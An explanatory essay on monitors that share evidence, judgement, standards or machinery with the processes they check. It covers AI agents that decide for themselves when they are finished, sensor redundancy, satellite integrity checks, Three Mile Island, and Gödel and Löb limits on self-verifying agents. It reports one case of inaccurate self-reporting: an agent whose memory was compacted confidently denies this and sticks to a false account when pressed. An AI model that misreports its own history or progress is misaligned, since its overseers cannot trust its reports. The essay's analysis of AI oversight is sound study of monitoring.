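# Self-monitoring instruments that share the blind spots of what they observe

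## What a self-monitor is, and how one decides that an AI agent is finished

A monitor is any instrument, program, model or person that reads signals from a process and reports whether the process is working. The process can be almost anything that does a job, such as a boiler, a clerk, a piece of software or an AI system searching an archive. A self-monitor is a monitor that is part of the process it watches, or that depends on the process for its evidence, judgement, standards or machinery. A clerk who proofreads her own letters is a self-monitor, and so is a program that writes the log its owner uses to judge it. Self-monitors need few extra resources, are always at hand, and catch a good many errors. But some faults in the process also disable the monitor, so its readings look normal while the work goes wrong.

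A monitor can fail to report an error, which is a miss, or report an error that does not exist, which is a false alarm. A blind spot is a class of errors that a monitor systematically misses. Some blind spots belong to the monitor alone. For example, a thermometer whose scale ends at 100 degrees cannot show 150, whatever it is measuring. An inherited blind spot exists because the monitor depends on the process it observes or was built like it, and a monitoring failure with that cause is a reflexive failure. Finding out what a monitor misses requires a reference, which is a source of truth about the outcome obtained without the process or the monitor. For the clerk, a customer's reply that the sum in the letter is wrong is a reference.

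None of this involves deceit. A process may also evade its monitor on purpose, but that is a separate problem with its own literature.

### Chance errors and structural errors

Suppose a letter contains 100 typing errors, and each time a clerk reads it she has a one-in-five chance of missing each error, independently of earlier readings. Her oversights are chance errors, so rereading reduces the number of typing errors left. She can expect 20 to remain after one reading, 4 after two, and fewer than one after three.

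Suppose that ten of the 100 errors are structural: they are words whose wrong spelling she believes to be right. The expected number of errors left after *k* readings is then 10 + 90 × 0.2^*k*. That makes 28 after the first reading, about 14 after the second and about 11 after the third, and the number never falls below ten. A colleague who learned spelling from the same faulty book could help her find the other 90 but would miss these ten, whereas a dictionary would expose them all. She cannot tell from her own tally whether structural errors remain, because the number of new errors she finds shrinks towards zero either way.

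### The blind spot of the eye

The term "blind spot" comes from anatomy. The eye has no light-detecting cells where the optic nerve leaves it, so each eye sees nothing in a patch of its field of view several degrees across. People do not notice a hole because the brain fills in the patch from its surroundings, and with both eyes open the other eye usually covers it.

The French scientist Edme Mariotte discovered the eye's blind spot in the 1660s. His letter about it to a colleague named Pecquet appeared with Pecquet's reply in 1668 as *A New Discovery Touching Vision*. Mariotte had noticed in dissections that the optic nerve enters the back of the eye somewhat above the middle and towards the nose, and he wanted to know what happens when an image falls exactly on it. He fixed a small round paper to a dark wall at eye height, and a second one about two feet to the right and a little lower.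 With his left eye shut and his right eye steady on the first paper, he backed away until, at about ten feet, the second paper vanished. It was still within his field of view, because he could see objects beyond it, and the least movement of the eye brought it back. Friends who repeated the experiment lost the paper too, though not always at the same distance. Pecquet replied that everyone wondered why nobody had noticed this before.

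Mariotte could find the gap because he had a reference. He had put the paper on the wall himself, so he knew that its disappearance had to be due to his eye. He wrongly took the gap as evidence that the choroid, a membrane behind the retina, was the seat of vision, and Pecquet disputed this with an argument about blood vessels. But the gap was real, which suggests that one can locate a blind spot without a correct theory of its cause.

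Pecquet also reported a variation by a M. Picard, who made a paper vanish with both eyes open. Each eye normally sees what the other misses, because their blind patches lie on opposite sides of the view. Picard used two marks and a fingertip to direct the eyes so that the image of one paper fell on both optic nerves at once, and neither eye could make up for the other's gap.

*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) reports a further effect of filling-in. It distinguishes percepts corrupted by noise from percepts the brain infers with no input, which is close to the distinction between chance and structural error. The 24 subjects saw two striped patches and had to choose the one with unbroken stripes; the other might have a small inset with stripes running crosswise. When the inset was in plain view, subjects chose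 correctly in 98.8% of trials. In the key trials, one patch lay partly in the blind spot and the other wholly outside it, and both looked unbroken. Only the patch partly in the blind spot could have hidden an inset, so the other was the safer choice. Subjects instead showed a preference of about 15% for the filled-in patch.

Two repetitions with new subjects gave biases of 12.5% and 13.2%. Part of this is unrelated to the blind spot, since subjects also showed a bias of 6.6% at a control position above it. But the preference was strongest at the blind spot, and when Ehinger and colleagues reversed the task and asked for the patch with the inset, subjects tended to pick the one they could really see. The effect is modest, but it shows that a gap in the input need not lower a person's trust in what appears there, and can even raise it.

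### How an AI agent comes to a stop

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, running in a loop with tools. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, such as a search for certain words. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to write its next request. Willison points out that having a goal implies a stopping condition. According to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the loop often ends when the task is complete, and developers commonly add a limit on the number of rounds.

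A stopping monitor decides whether an agent should stop or continue. Very often the agent makes this decision itself. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that 13 of 17 widely used software frameworks for building agents stop on a signal from the model. The signal may be a set phrase, a call to a special finishing tool, or a reply that requests no tool. Three other frameworks use ordinary code to decide, and the documentation for the last one was unclear. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so the count is weak evidence about agents in general, but it does show that the arrangement is common.

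The source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, gives a run the status FINISHED when the agent replies with text and no tool request. The code defines FINISHED as having completed the current task, and has a separate status, STUCK, for runs that cannot proceed. OpenHands therefore records the task as completed even if the agent sends such a reply halfway through it.

Wang and colleagues tested what models report about their own progress on simulated customer-service tasks. To get a reference to compare with the model's report, they replayed each conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and derived the true stage of the task from that copy's state. They did this before looking at the report.

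A finished customer-service task leaves a visible result, such as a changed setting or an issued refund. It is harder to tell when a search task is finished, because nothing in the world changes when an agent finds the last relevant document. One practitioner's guide, tianpan.co's *Deep Research Agents* (2026), describes several stopping rules for search tasks. An agent can stop when its new queries start to resemble its old ones, when it has answered every sub-question it listed at the start, or when it has used up a fixed budget. The guide rates the list of sub-questions as the most reliable rule, but warns that an agent that overlooks an important sub-question will settle on an incomplete answer. Anthropic describes another arrangement, in which one call to a language model does the searching and a second call evaluates the results and decides whether to search further. *Don't Stop Early*,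 by Choubey, Huang and colleagues, lists stopping too soon among the reasons why research agents in companies fail to produce reports that people can base decisions on.

### The archive with 10,000 reports

In a hypothetical example, an engineering company has an archive of 10,000 inspection reports, and an agent has to find the 100 that describe corroded pipes. It searches by keyword, using words from the request, its own stock of synonyms and the reports it has already found. In 80 of the relevant reports, the inspectors wrote "corrosion", "rust" or "pitting". The other 20 come from a firm that the company bought years ago, whose inspectors wrote "wastage" and none of the other words. In this example, the agent never tries "wastage".

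A stopping monitor reads the agent's log, which records each search's keywords, the reports it returned and how many relevant ones were new. The monitor declares the work complete after 50 searches in a row have returned no new relevant reports. At first almost every search adds relevant reports, but new ones become less frequent. After the agent finds its eightieth, each search returns only reports it already has or irrelevant ones. Fifty searches later the monitor declares the work complete, although 20 relevant reports are still missing.

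The usual measure for such a search is recall, the share of all relevant items that the search has found. Here the agent has found 80 of 100 reports, so recall is 80%. The monitor cannot compute this figure, because the log contains only the 80 reports that the agent found. A miss occurs when the monitor declares the search complete while relevant reports are still outstanding. A false alarm would occur if it told the agent to keep searching when the agent already had every report.

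A higher threshold recovers only the reports that the agent has missed by chance. With a limit of 5 searches that find nothing new, the monitor might have stopped the agent during an unlucky run, at 70 reports, and a limit of 50 recovers ten more. A limit of 500 adds 450 searches but leaves the same 20 reports missing, because no search that the agent can frame will find them, and the log looks the same however long it grows. These 20 omissions are structural, and the monitor inherits the agent's blind spot. It might recognise a report on "wastage" at once if it received one, but it receives only what the agent's searches return.

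The monitor's count is also correct, since fifty searches did bring nothing new. The error is to infer from "the agent finds nothing more" that "there is nothing more to find", and only a reference can show that this inference is false. Somebody could read all 10,000 reports and count, but the company used the agent to avoid that work.

### What a monitor can share with its process

The archive monitor shares evidence with the agent, because both depend on the same search results. A monitor can also share judgement, standards or machinery with the process it observes, and each of these four hides a different kind of error.

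Judgement is shared when the same mind, or the same model, does the work and checks it. Suppose the company replaces the counting rule with a second copy of the agent's language model, which rereads every report the agent has rejected. If the model wrongly treats "pitting" as a manufacturing defect, the first copy will reject a report that mentions it, and the second will probably approve the rejection, even though this time it has the evidence.

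Standards define what counts as good or complete work. When an agent writes its own list of sub-questions, its monitor uses the same list as the standard. If the agent is researching a company that bought another firm, and no sub-question covers that firm, the agent does not search for the firm's reports, and the monitor still finds every item on the list complete.

Machinery means the equipment that both the agent and the monitor run on. If the archive's search index has lost a folder, the agent cannot find the reports in that folder, and neither can an auditor who checks the agent's work through the same index. In a simpler case, the agent and the monitor run on the same computer, so if the computer fails, the monitor cannot raise an alarm.

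Most real monitors share more than one of these with the agent, so fixing one may leave the rest in place. A second copy of the model that only reads the log shares both the agent's evidence and its judgement. Replacing it with another company's model would reduce the overlap in judgement, but the new monitor would still see only the log and would still miss the reports on "wastage".

### Two descriptions by AI agents

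Two texts that present themselves as the work of AI agents describe the same problem. One is a post for Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its author signs as DenneTA, names Claude Opus as the underlying model, and published the text on a blog in March 2026. The other is an undated essay by an account on the social network Bluesky that signs as Lumen. Both are self-published and neither includes a test, so they describe the problem but are not evidence for it.

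Their authorship is also uncertain. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined the timing of posts during the forum's first weeks. Agents there wake on a fixed schedule, so a steady rhythm suggests that an agent is running by itself, and an erratic one suggests that a person is prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a steady rhythm, 54.8% had an erratic one, and the rest fell in between. Li also reports that a security flaw had allowed people to post as any agent. This is reason enough to treat "written by an AI" as the account's own claim, though none of the evidence is about DenneTA or Lumen in particular.

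In *The Introspection Illusion*, DenneTA objects to the fashion among agents for logging and auditing their own decisions. The same model produces both the actions and the reports about them, so another layer of monitoring adds more output from the same system, not an independent observer. On this view, self-monitoring can establish consistency (whether the agent did what it said it would do) but not correctness (whether that was the right thing to do). The archive monitor, for example, can confirm that the agent ran 50 more searches but not that they were the right ones. Taken strictly, though, the argument is too strong, because a second look by the same system does catch chance errors, as the clerk's second reading does, and some of those are errors of substance.

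*The Monitoring System Is the Failing System*, by @museical.bsky.social, breaks the problem down further, much like the four dependencies above. An explanation of an act comes from the same source as the act, and so quickly that no independent check fits between them. The author's standard for rating its earlier posts can shift without the author noticing. Even an external counter doesn't solve the problem, because its reading arrives through the author's context window, the text a language model can take in at one time, and the system under suspicion then interprets it.

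The essay's one partial remedy is to count whether something happened before trying to explain why. Lumen concedes that a count of 12 replies doesn't show whether any of them contained a real thought. The stopping monitor in the archive already counts without explaining, and its figures are right.

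## Why shared evidence hides the same errors from process and monitor

The archive's stopping monitor only counts. A more sophisticated monitor could fit a curve to the rate at which new reports turn up, or use a large language model to assess the log. Neither would show whether the reports on "wastage" exist, because both would rely on the same log. The same reasoning applies to thermometers and reactor valves.

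### The indistinguishability argument

Let Z be all the evidence a monitor receives. The monitor turns Z into a report f(Z), where f can be any rule, from a simple threshold to a neural network.

Suppose archive A holds 80 relevant reports, and the agent finds them all. Archive B, the one from the example, holds the same 80 and another 20 that none of the agent's searches return. In place of those 20, archive A has 20 irrelevant reports that the same searches also fail to return. The agent therefore gets the same results in both archives, and the two logs are identical. Because the monitor's report depends only on the log, the monitor must give the same report for both. Declaring the search complete would miss the error in archive B, and declaring it incomplete would raise a false alarm in archive A.

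Changing the monitor's threshold or giving it more computation only replaces f with another function of Z, so the same argument applies. If a second monitor reads the log, its report g(Z) is also a function of Z, and so is the result of any vote or debate between the two. A monitor that makes random choices may give different reports on different days, but its probability of raising an alarm is the same for both archives.

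Like the monitor, the agent bases its decisions on its search results. It stops in both archives for the same reason that the monitor approves in both, so their errors coincide. This argument does not depend on a system reasoning about itself, unlike the theorems of Gödel and Turing.

A monitor with a large vocabulary could notice that the agent never tried "wastage", and suggesting the word would be useful. But the monitor would make the same suggestion for archive A, where the word leads nowhere. Only running the search would show whether the word helps, and that search adds new evidence to Z.

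Prior knowledge does not solve this problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if there is a fault to its probability if there is none. When both situations produce the same evidence, this ratio is 1. If a company knows from past audits that one archive in ten has a vocabulary problem, the monitor can start with a probability of one in ten, but reading the log will not change it.

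The argument covers only faults that leave the evidence unchanged. If the agent skips a search it had planned, the log is different, and a better monitor may catch the omission. Many faults leave a trace only some of the time. Suppose a fault leaves an unmistakable trace in 10% of runs, and in the other 90% the evidence looks the same as in healthy runs. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy runs can catch at most 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9% of the faults. To catch half of them, it would have to raise false alarms in 44% of healthy runs.

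### The same limit in information theory and control theory

Information theory has a general form of this result, the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces one's uncertainty about another. If S is the true situation, healthy or faulty, the inequality reads

I(S; f(Z)) ≤ I(S; Z).

The monitor's report carries at most as much information about the situation as the evidence does. If the evidence has the same distribution in both situations, the report carries no information about which one occurred. The bound also holds when the evidence carries a fraction of a bit. It assumes that the situation affects the report only through the evidence, so it no longer applies once the monitor has another source. A poor monitor may fall far below the bound, because a simple rule can miss much of the information in the log that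 a better rule could use.

The same limit appears in control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. Engineers describe a system by its state, the list of quantities that determine how it will behave, and they usually measure only some of these. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state, so it is not observable if two different states produce the same measurements forever.

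A car with only a speedometer is a simple example. Its state consists of its position and speed. A complete record of its speed gives the distance travelled since the start, but not the starting position, so two cars that set out five kilometres apart and drive in the same way produce identical records. A longer record or a more accurate speedometer would not distinguish them, but a single sighting of a milestone would, because it gives the car's position.

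### Three thermometers

Engineers often guard against sensor faults by installing several sensors and checking whether they agree. Suppose three thermometers measure the temperature of a 20-degree room. The monitor averages the readings to estimate the temperature, then subtracts this estimate from each reading to get the residuals. If all three thermometers work perfectly, the residuals are zero.

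If the third thermometer reads three degrees too high, the readings are 20, 20 and 23. Their average is 21 and the residuals are −1, −1 and 2. To check whether the residuals exceed ordinary noise, the monitor can sum their squares, which gives 6, and divide by the variance of the noise. If a healthy thermometer typically errs by half a degree (a standard deviation of 0.5, so a variance of 0.25), the result is 24. With three healthy thermometers, the result would exceed 6 only about once in twenty checks, so the monitor raises an alarm.

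Now suppose the manufacturer calibrated all three against the same faulty standard, and each reads three degrees too high. The readings are 23, 23 and 23, the average is 23, and the residuals are all zero. Three accurate thermometers in a room at 23 degrees would produce the same readings, so no check on the readings can tell the two cases apart. A thermostat that uses the average and aims for 20 would hold the room at 17. Thirty thermometers with the same error would agree just as well.

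When two of the three thermometers share the error, the check raises an alarm but points to the only thermometer that works, which is worse than raising no alarm. The readings are then 20, 23 and 23, which average 22, so the working thermometer has the largest residual, −2, while the other two have residuals of 1.

Each set of errors has a visible part and a hidden part. In the first example, the errors (0, 0, 3) split into (−1, −1, 2) and (1, 1, 1). The visible part, (−1, −1, 2), is exactly the residuals. The hidden part, (1, 1, 1), is common to all three and goes into the estimate, making it 21 instead of 20.

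### The general rule for residuals

The same split exists for any number of sensors and unknowns, as long as the relation between them is linear. Write the readings as

y = Hx + e,

where x lists the *n* unknown quantities, y lists the *m* readings, e lists the errors that faults add to the readings, and H is a table of numbers, a matrix, that gives the readings healthy sensors would produce for each x. For the thermometers, H is a single column of three ones. The usual method of estimation, least squares, chooses the x that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. In effect it replaces y with the nearest set of readings that some true x could have produced without faults. The residuals are what remains.

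All the fault-free readings together form the column space of H, the set of all vectors Hc for some c. If the errors happen to be such a vector, e = Hc, then

y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c).

The faulty readings for the true state x are identical to the healthy readings for the state x + c. Least squares therefore returns an estimate that is wrong by exactly c, with the same residuals as if there had been no fault. In geometric terms, *GPS Easy Suite II* (Borre, 2009) explains that the residuals always lie in the left nullspace of the matrix, which is orthogonal to its column space. The residuals therefore cannot reveal any part of the errors that lies in the column space.

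*Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) derives the same result for power grids, where operators estimate the state of the network from many meters and use residuals to identify bad readings. The paper is about attackers who tamper with meters, but the algebra does not depend on what caused the errors, and a shared calibration error can produce the same error vector as an attacker.

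An error can escape notice without lying exactly in the column space, because a monitor has to tolerate some noise. Readings of 22.9, 23.0 and 23.1 leave residuals below any reasonable threshold, although the estimate is off by three degrees. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) extends this to grids with nonlinear equations, where fault-free readings form a curved surface instead of a flat space. Residual size cannot reliably distinguish faulty readings that are close enough to this surface from normal ones.

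Adding a sensor without adding an unknown helps detect some faults. The column space of H has at most *n* dimensions, while the space of possible errors has *m*, one for each sensor, so each extra sensor adds a direction in which errors are visible. Independent faults are then unlikely to produce an undetectable error of the form Hc, but faults with a common cause may produce one however many sensors there are.

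### How a satellite receiver checks its own position

Aircraft routinely use this kind of check. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its distance to each satellite, which it measures by timing radio signals. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the receiver uses spare satellites to check that the measured distances agree with one another.

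The number of satellites needed depends on the number of unknowns. With four satellites, the receiver can find a position that fits all four distances exactly, so the residuals are zero even if one satellite is faulty. With five, the distances can disagree. To find the faulty satellite, the receiver can leave out each in turn and check whether the rest agree, but at least five must remain, because four would always agree. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* gives the same counts for a single satellite system: four for a position, five to detect one faulty satellite and six to exclude it. Thermometers follow the same pattern with one unknown. One thermometer gives a temperature, two can disagree, and three can show which one differs from the others.

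The US Federal Aviation Administration (2009) accepts an air-pressure altimeter in place of one satellite in either check. The altimeter adds an equation as a satellite would, but does not depend on the satellites.

The counts are minimums, because the satellites must also be well placed. If the satellites other than number five leave the receiver's position uncertain along some line, an error in number five can shift the estimated position along that line while its measurement still agrees with the others. The error then lies in the column space, even though only one satellite is faulty.

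*The Global Positioning System* (National Research Council, 1995) quotes a requirement that a receiver using RAIM must detect, with a probability of at least 0.999, when a satellite malfunction pushes the position error past its permitted limit. That figure applies to a fault in one satellite, so it is not the probability of detecting just any fault in the system.

Some errors common to every satellite are harmless. If all the measured distances are 300 metres too long, the receiver treats the excess as an error of a millionth of a second in its own clock and still computes the right position. Other shared errors can make the position wrong while all the distances still agree. For example, if the ground stations of one satellite system use a wrong value for the Earth's rotation, every satellite may broadcast an orbit turned by the same small angle, and the receiver then computes a position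 turned by that angle too.

Advanced RAIM, a proposed successor, addresses part of this. *Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023) describes it as extending RAIM to several satellite systems and two radio frequencies. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, one of its aims is to keep air navigation from a "brittle dependence" on the health of the underlying systems. If the American GPS and the European Galileo have separate ground stations, an error in the orbits of one makes its measurements disagree with those of the other. A receiver using several systems can track 25 to 35 satellites, against about five to ten from one system. However, *Fault Detection and Exclusion* also points out that using more satellites makes it more likely that at least one is faulty at any given time.

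### Estimating what the agent has left to find

Thermometers can at least give conflicting readings, whereas the archive monitor has only a list of finds. Statisticians can use such a list to estimate how much remains to be found, with a method called the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The estimated chance that the next draw brings something new is the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws.

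If any one of the draws so far had come last, its item would have been new only if no other draw had produced it. The share of draws whose items appear exactly once in the record therefore indicates how often a draw produces something new at this stage.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each search in the archive returns one of the 80 reachable reports at random. After 400 searches, the expected number of reports seen exactly once is

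400 × (79/80)^399 ≈ 2.6.

Dividing by 400 gives an estimated chance of about 0.7% that the next search will find something new. The true chance is also about 0.7%, because on average the agent has yet to find about 0.5 of the 80 reports.

The monitor can also use the record to estimate the total number of relevant reports. The Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use to count species, takes the number of items found and adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. After 400 searches, about 2.6 reports have turned up once and 6.7 twice, so the estimator adds 2.6² / (2 × 6.7), or about 0.5, giving an estimated total of 80. The monitor would calculate that the agent has found over 99% of the relevant reports, but the archive holds 100 relevant reports, so true recall is just under 80%.

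Both formulas correctly describe the reports that the searches can return, and running 800 searches would only increase confidence in their estimates. The 20 reports on "wastage" cannot appear in any draw, so they do not affect how often the others appear once or twice. Archive A and archive B therefore produce the same counts with the same probabilities, as the indistinguishability argument requires.

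Software testers also have to decide when to stop. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating each new behaviour of the tested program as a species and applying the ecologists' estimators. In his example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library, and a species was a path through the library's code. The table shows the state of the test after 12 and 24 hours.

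| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |
| Expected wait for the next new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |

Böhme recommends continuing at 12 hours and probably stopping at 24. The later results supported this advice, as six more days raised the estimated share of paths found only from about 98% to 99.7%. AFL displays the time since the last new path, which is the same kind of signal as the archive monitor's run of searches without a find, and Böhme shows that it is a poor guide. The last new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours but 31 seconds old at 24 hours, when far less was left to find. Estimates of the discovery rate based on this interval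 could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds, whereas the Good–Turing estimate changed smoothly.

The archive monitor would therefore do better with Good–Turing than with its limit of 50. If one of the 80 reachable reports is still missing, 50 searches in a row will fail to return it 53% of the time, so the limit often stops the search a little early. But switching to Good–Turing would reduce only chance errors.

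A footnote in Böhme's paper restricts all the statistical claims to inputs that AFL can generate by altering its starting files with its own methods. When AFL has found no crash, the estimate gives an upper limit on the probability that AFL's next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) words the guarantee in the same way, for the next input that the fuzzer generates. The guarantee does not cover a customer who opens a kind of file that AFL never produces.

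Extrapolation can fail when the sampling changes, as it did in one of Böhme's forecasts. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had run 70.5% of the library's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL adapting its inputs to what it has already found, which broke the forecast's assumption that future inputs would resemble past ones.

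### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. When the pressure had dropped, the control system sent the valve a command to close, which turned off a light on the control panel. But the valve had stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while the operators believed it was shut, and the reactor core partly melted.

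The light responded to the command to close the valve. The control system sent the same command whether the valve closed or stayed open, so the light went out either way. When the valve stayed open, the control system and the light meant to check it were both wrong. A brighter bulb or a second light on the same wire would have had the same problem. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the missing position indicator among the root causes in its summary of the accident, and remarks that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

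The operators had evidence beyond the light. The pipe past the valve was hot, as expected with a leak, but they attributed this to a smaller leak they already knew about. IChemE also cites a poor water-level indicator on the relief tank and an excess of alarms. The indistinguishability argument therefore explains why the light was useless in this fault, but does not by itself explain why the operators took so long.

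After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task II.D* called for design changes to give "positive indication of valve position". An instrument that does this responds to the valve's actual position, so an open valve and a closed one no longer give the same reading. The task also required power companies to test relief and safety valves under the full range of operating and accident conditions, which makes the fault less likely.

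### An agent that denied its memory had been compacted

An AI agent can be in a similar position regarding its own history. When a long conversation fills the model's context window, many agents undergo compaction, in which a separate program has the conversation summarised and replaces it with the summary. Waites (2026) describes testing such a program in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, a guest post on a mathematics blog.

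Waites set the threshold to zero so that a single message triggered compaction. According to the program's log, compaction ran and reduced 3,404 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to 541. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it correctly explained what compaction is but denied that it had happened. It agreed that its context window contained a summary and described the contents accurately. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had supplied it at the start of the conversation as a kind of briefing, and it held to this when he pressed it.

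Waites attributes the error to compaction, which deletes the agent's memory of the time before the summary. Without that memory, the agent can't know that the summary replaced an earlier conversation. Its window begins with the summary, and could contain the same text if the agent really had received a briefing at the start.

He then added one line to the information the agent receives with each message, a count of how many times compaction had occurred. With the same model and instructions, the agent now answered that there had been one compaction cycle. Software outside the model supplied the count, and because that software was running both before and after the compaction, it could detect the change.

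This is a single demonstration, and it is not a pure case of identical evidence. The summary was labeled as a summary, and an agent that knew how such systems work might have treated the label as a strong hint. Without the counter, the most defensible answer would have been that compaction had probably occurred, or that the agent could not tell. So the missing evidence explains why the agent could not be certain, but not why it was confident of the wrong answer.

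The result also bears on Lumen's objection to external counters. Waites's counter reached the agent through its context window, like everything else, and still corrected the answer. The agent could have misread the counter's line, but the line made the text different in the two situations, which reflecting on the summary could not have done.

In Waites's second example of the same gap, a user may reply at once, or go to a café and come back two hours later. Unless the message has a timestamp, the agent receives the same text in both cases.

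### Three claims about what a monitor can know

Three claims about a monitor's blind spot are easy to confuse. The first is that the monitor cannot use Z to locate its misses. The archive monitor cannot identify the missing reports, and the light at Three Mile Island could not have identified the occasion when the valve stuck.

The second, stronger claim is that the monitor cannot estimate from Z how many such misses there are. The number of chance errors can be estimated without identifying them. After a week of testing, Böhme could estimate that AFL had about 16 paths still to find, 5,408 in total against 5,392 found, without knowing which they were. The number of structural errors cannot be estimated this way. The log would be the same whether the archive held 0 or 200 unreachable reports, though recall would be 100% in the first case and 29% in the second. Any estimate that the monitor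 computes from the log is therefore wrong by at least 100 reports in one of the two cases. The monitor might start from a typical figure for other archives, but somebody must have obtained that figure by other means.

Although a monitor cannot detect errors in its blind spot, designers who know the blind spot exists can program the monitor to report it. For example, a satellite receiver's residuals are zero whenever it has only four satellites, so they give no warning of a fault. But its designers knew how many satellites the check needs and how they must be placed, and they programmed the receiver to compare these requirements with the satellites in view. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* explains that the receiver notifies the pilot when the coverage is not good enough for a given phase of flight. The pilot then knows that the check is unavailable, but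 not whether a satellite is faulty.

The archive monitor could carry a similar warning. If an employee who remembers the takeover mentioned that the other firm's inspectors used their own vocabulary, the monitor could note in its report that "complete" does not cover that firm. The note would be true whether the firm had left 20 relevant reports or none. To estimate how many relevant reports the agent's searches missed, somebody has to read reports they never returned, such as a random sample.

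## What theorems about self-reference prove about monitors

The archive monitor has a blind spot because its log is the same whether or not reports are missing. Another common explanation for such blind spots is that no system can see its own limits. Theorems from logic, computer science and physics rule out much less than this, though writers cite them in support. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016), for example, attributes limits of self-inspection to paradoxes of self-reference and incompleteness theorems.

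### Gödel's second theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, precise enough that a machine can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to systems that can do a certain amount of arithmetic. If such a system F is consistent, it cannot prove Cons(F), an arithmetic sentence expressing that F does not prove 0 = 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

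A sentence of arithmetic can be about proofs because Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves

G ↔ "F does not prove G".

If F proved G, it could also verify that proof and would prove "F proves G". By the equivalence, it would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. F can reproduce this argument internally, so it proves that Cons(F) implies G. If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

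Suppose a monitor is a formal system F of this kind, and its owner asks it to prove Cons(F), the sentence expressing its own consistency. A consistent monitor cannot prove Cons(F), but an inconsistent one can, because it proves every statement. An owner who receives such a proof can therefore conclude that the monitor is inconsistent. This result depends on how the sentence expresses consistency. Under an unusual definition of proof due to J. Barkley Rosser, a consistent system can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

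A system can still detect its own inconsistency, even though it cannot certify its consistency. A program can list the proofs of F one by one and check whether any of them ends in 0 = 1. If F is inconsistent, the program will find such a proof after a finite time, and F itself can confirm it. If F is consistent, the search never ends, and no amount of searching rules out a later contradiction.

Gödel's theorem also allows a different system to prove a theory consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, using a principle called transfinite induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. His proof is valid, but it may not convince someone who doubts Peano arithmetic, because they may doubt Gentzen's principle too.

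Some systems are too weak for the theorem to apply. The theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every statement in its language. A thermometer or a counter of fruitless searches proves no statements, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls attempts to apply Gödel's results elsewhere in philosophy much more controversial than their place in logic.

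### Löb's theorem and the reasoner that must trust its own proofs

Consistency is a modest virtue, since a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. A user would rather know that whatever the system proves is true. F cannot express this in a single sentence, because its language has no way of defining truth for its own sentences. Logicians therefore use a separate sentence for each statement A:

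"F proves A" → A.

In 1955 Martin Löb showed that the formal system F proves the sentence "if F proves A, then A" exactly when F also proves A. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows when A is 0 = 1. The sentence is then equivalent to Cons(F), the statement that F is consistent, so by Löb's theorem F could prove Cons(F) only if it also proved 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem limits what an agent that acts only on proof can approve. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents, as a program might when it rewrites itself. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in F that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. Because the agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, it needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves in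 F that an action serves the goal, the action does serve it. This guarantee consists of sentences of the form "F proves A" → A for statements that the agent has not yet proved, and Löb's theorem excludes those sentences.

The same problem arises if the successor uses a stronger system. The stronger system proves everything that F proves, so a guarantee for it would include one for F. The agent can approve a successor that uses a sufficiently weak system, just as set theory can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. But if agents can approve only successors with weaker systems, each generation will have less reasoning power than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

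The obstacle arises when an agent must approve all of a successor's actions in advance. If the agent keeps running and the successor submits a proof before each action, the agent can check the proof line by line. The agent then has its own proof of the statement, which Löb's theorem does not prevent. This requires no general guarantee that the successor's proofs are sound, but it takes time and the successor cannot act alone.

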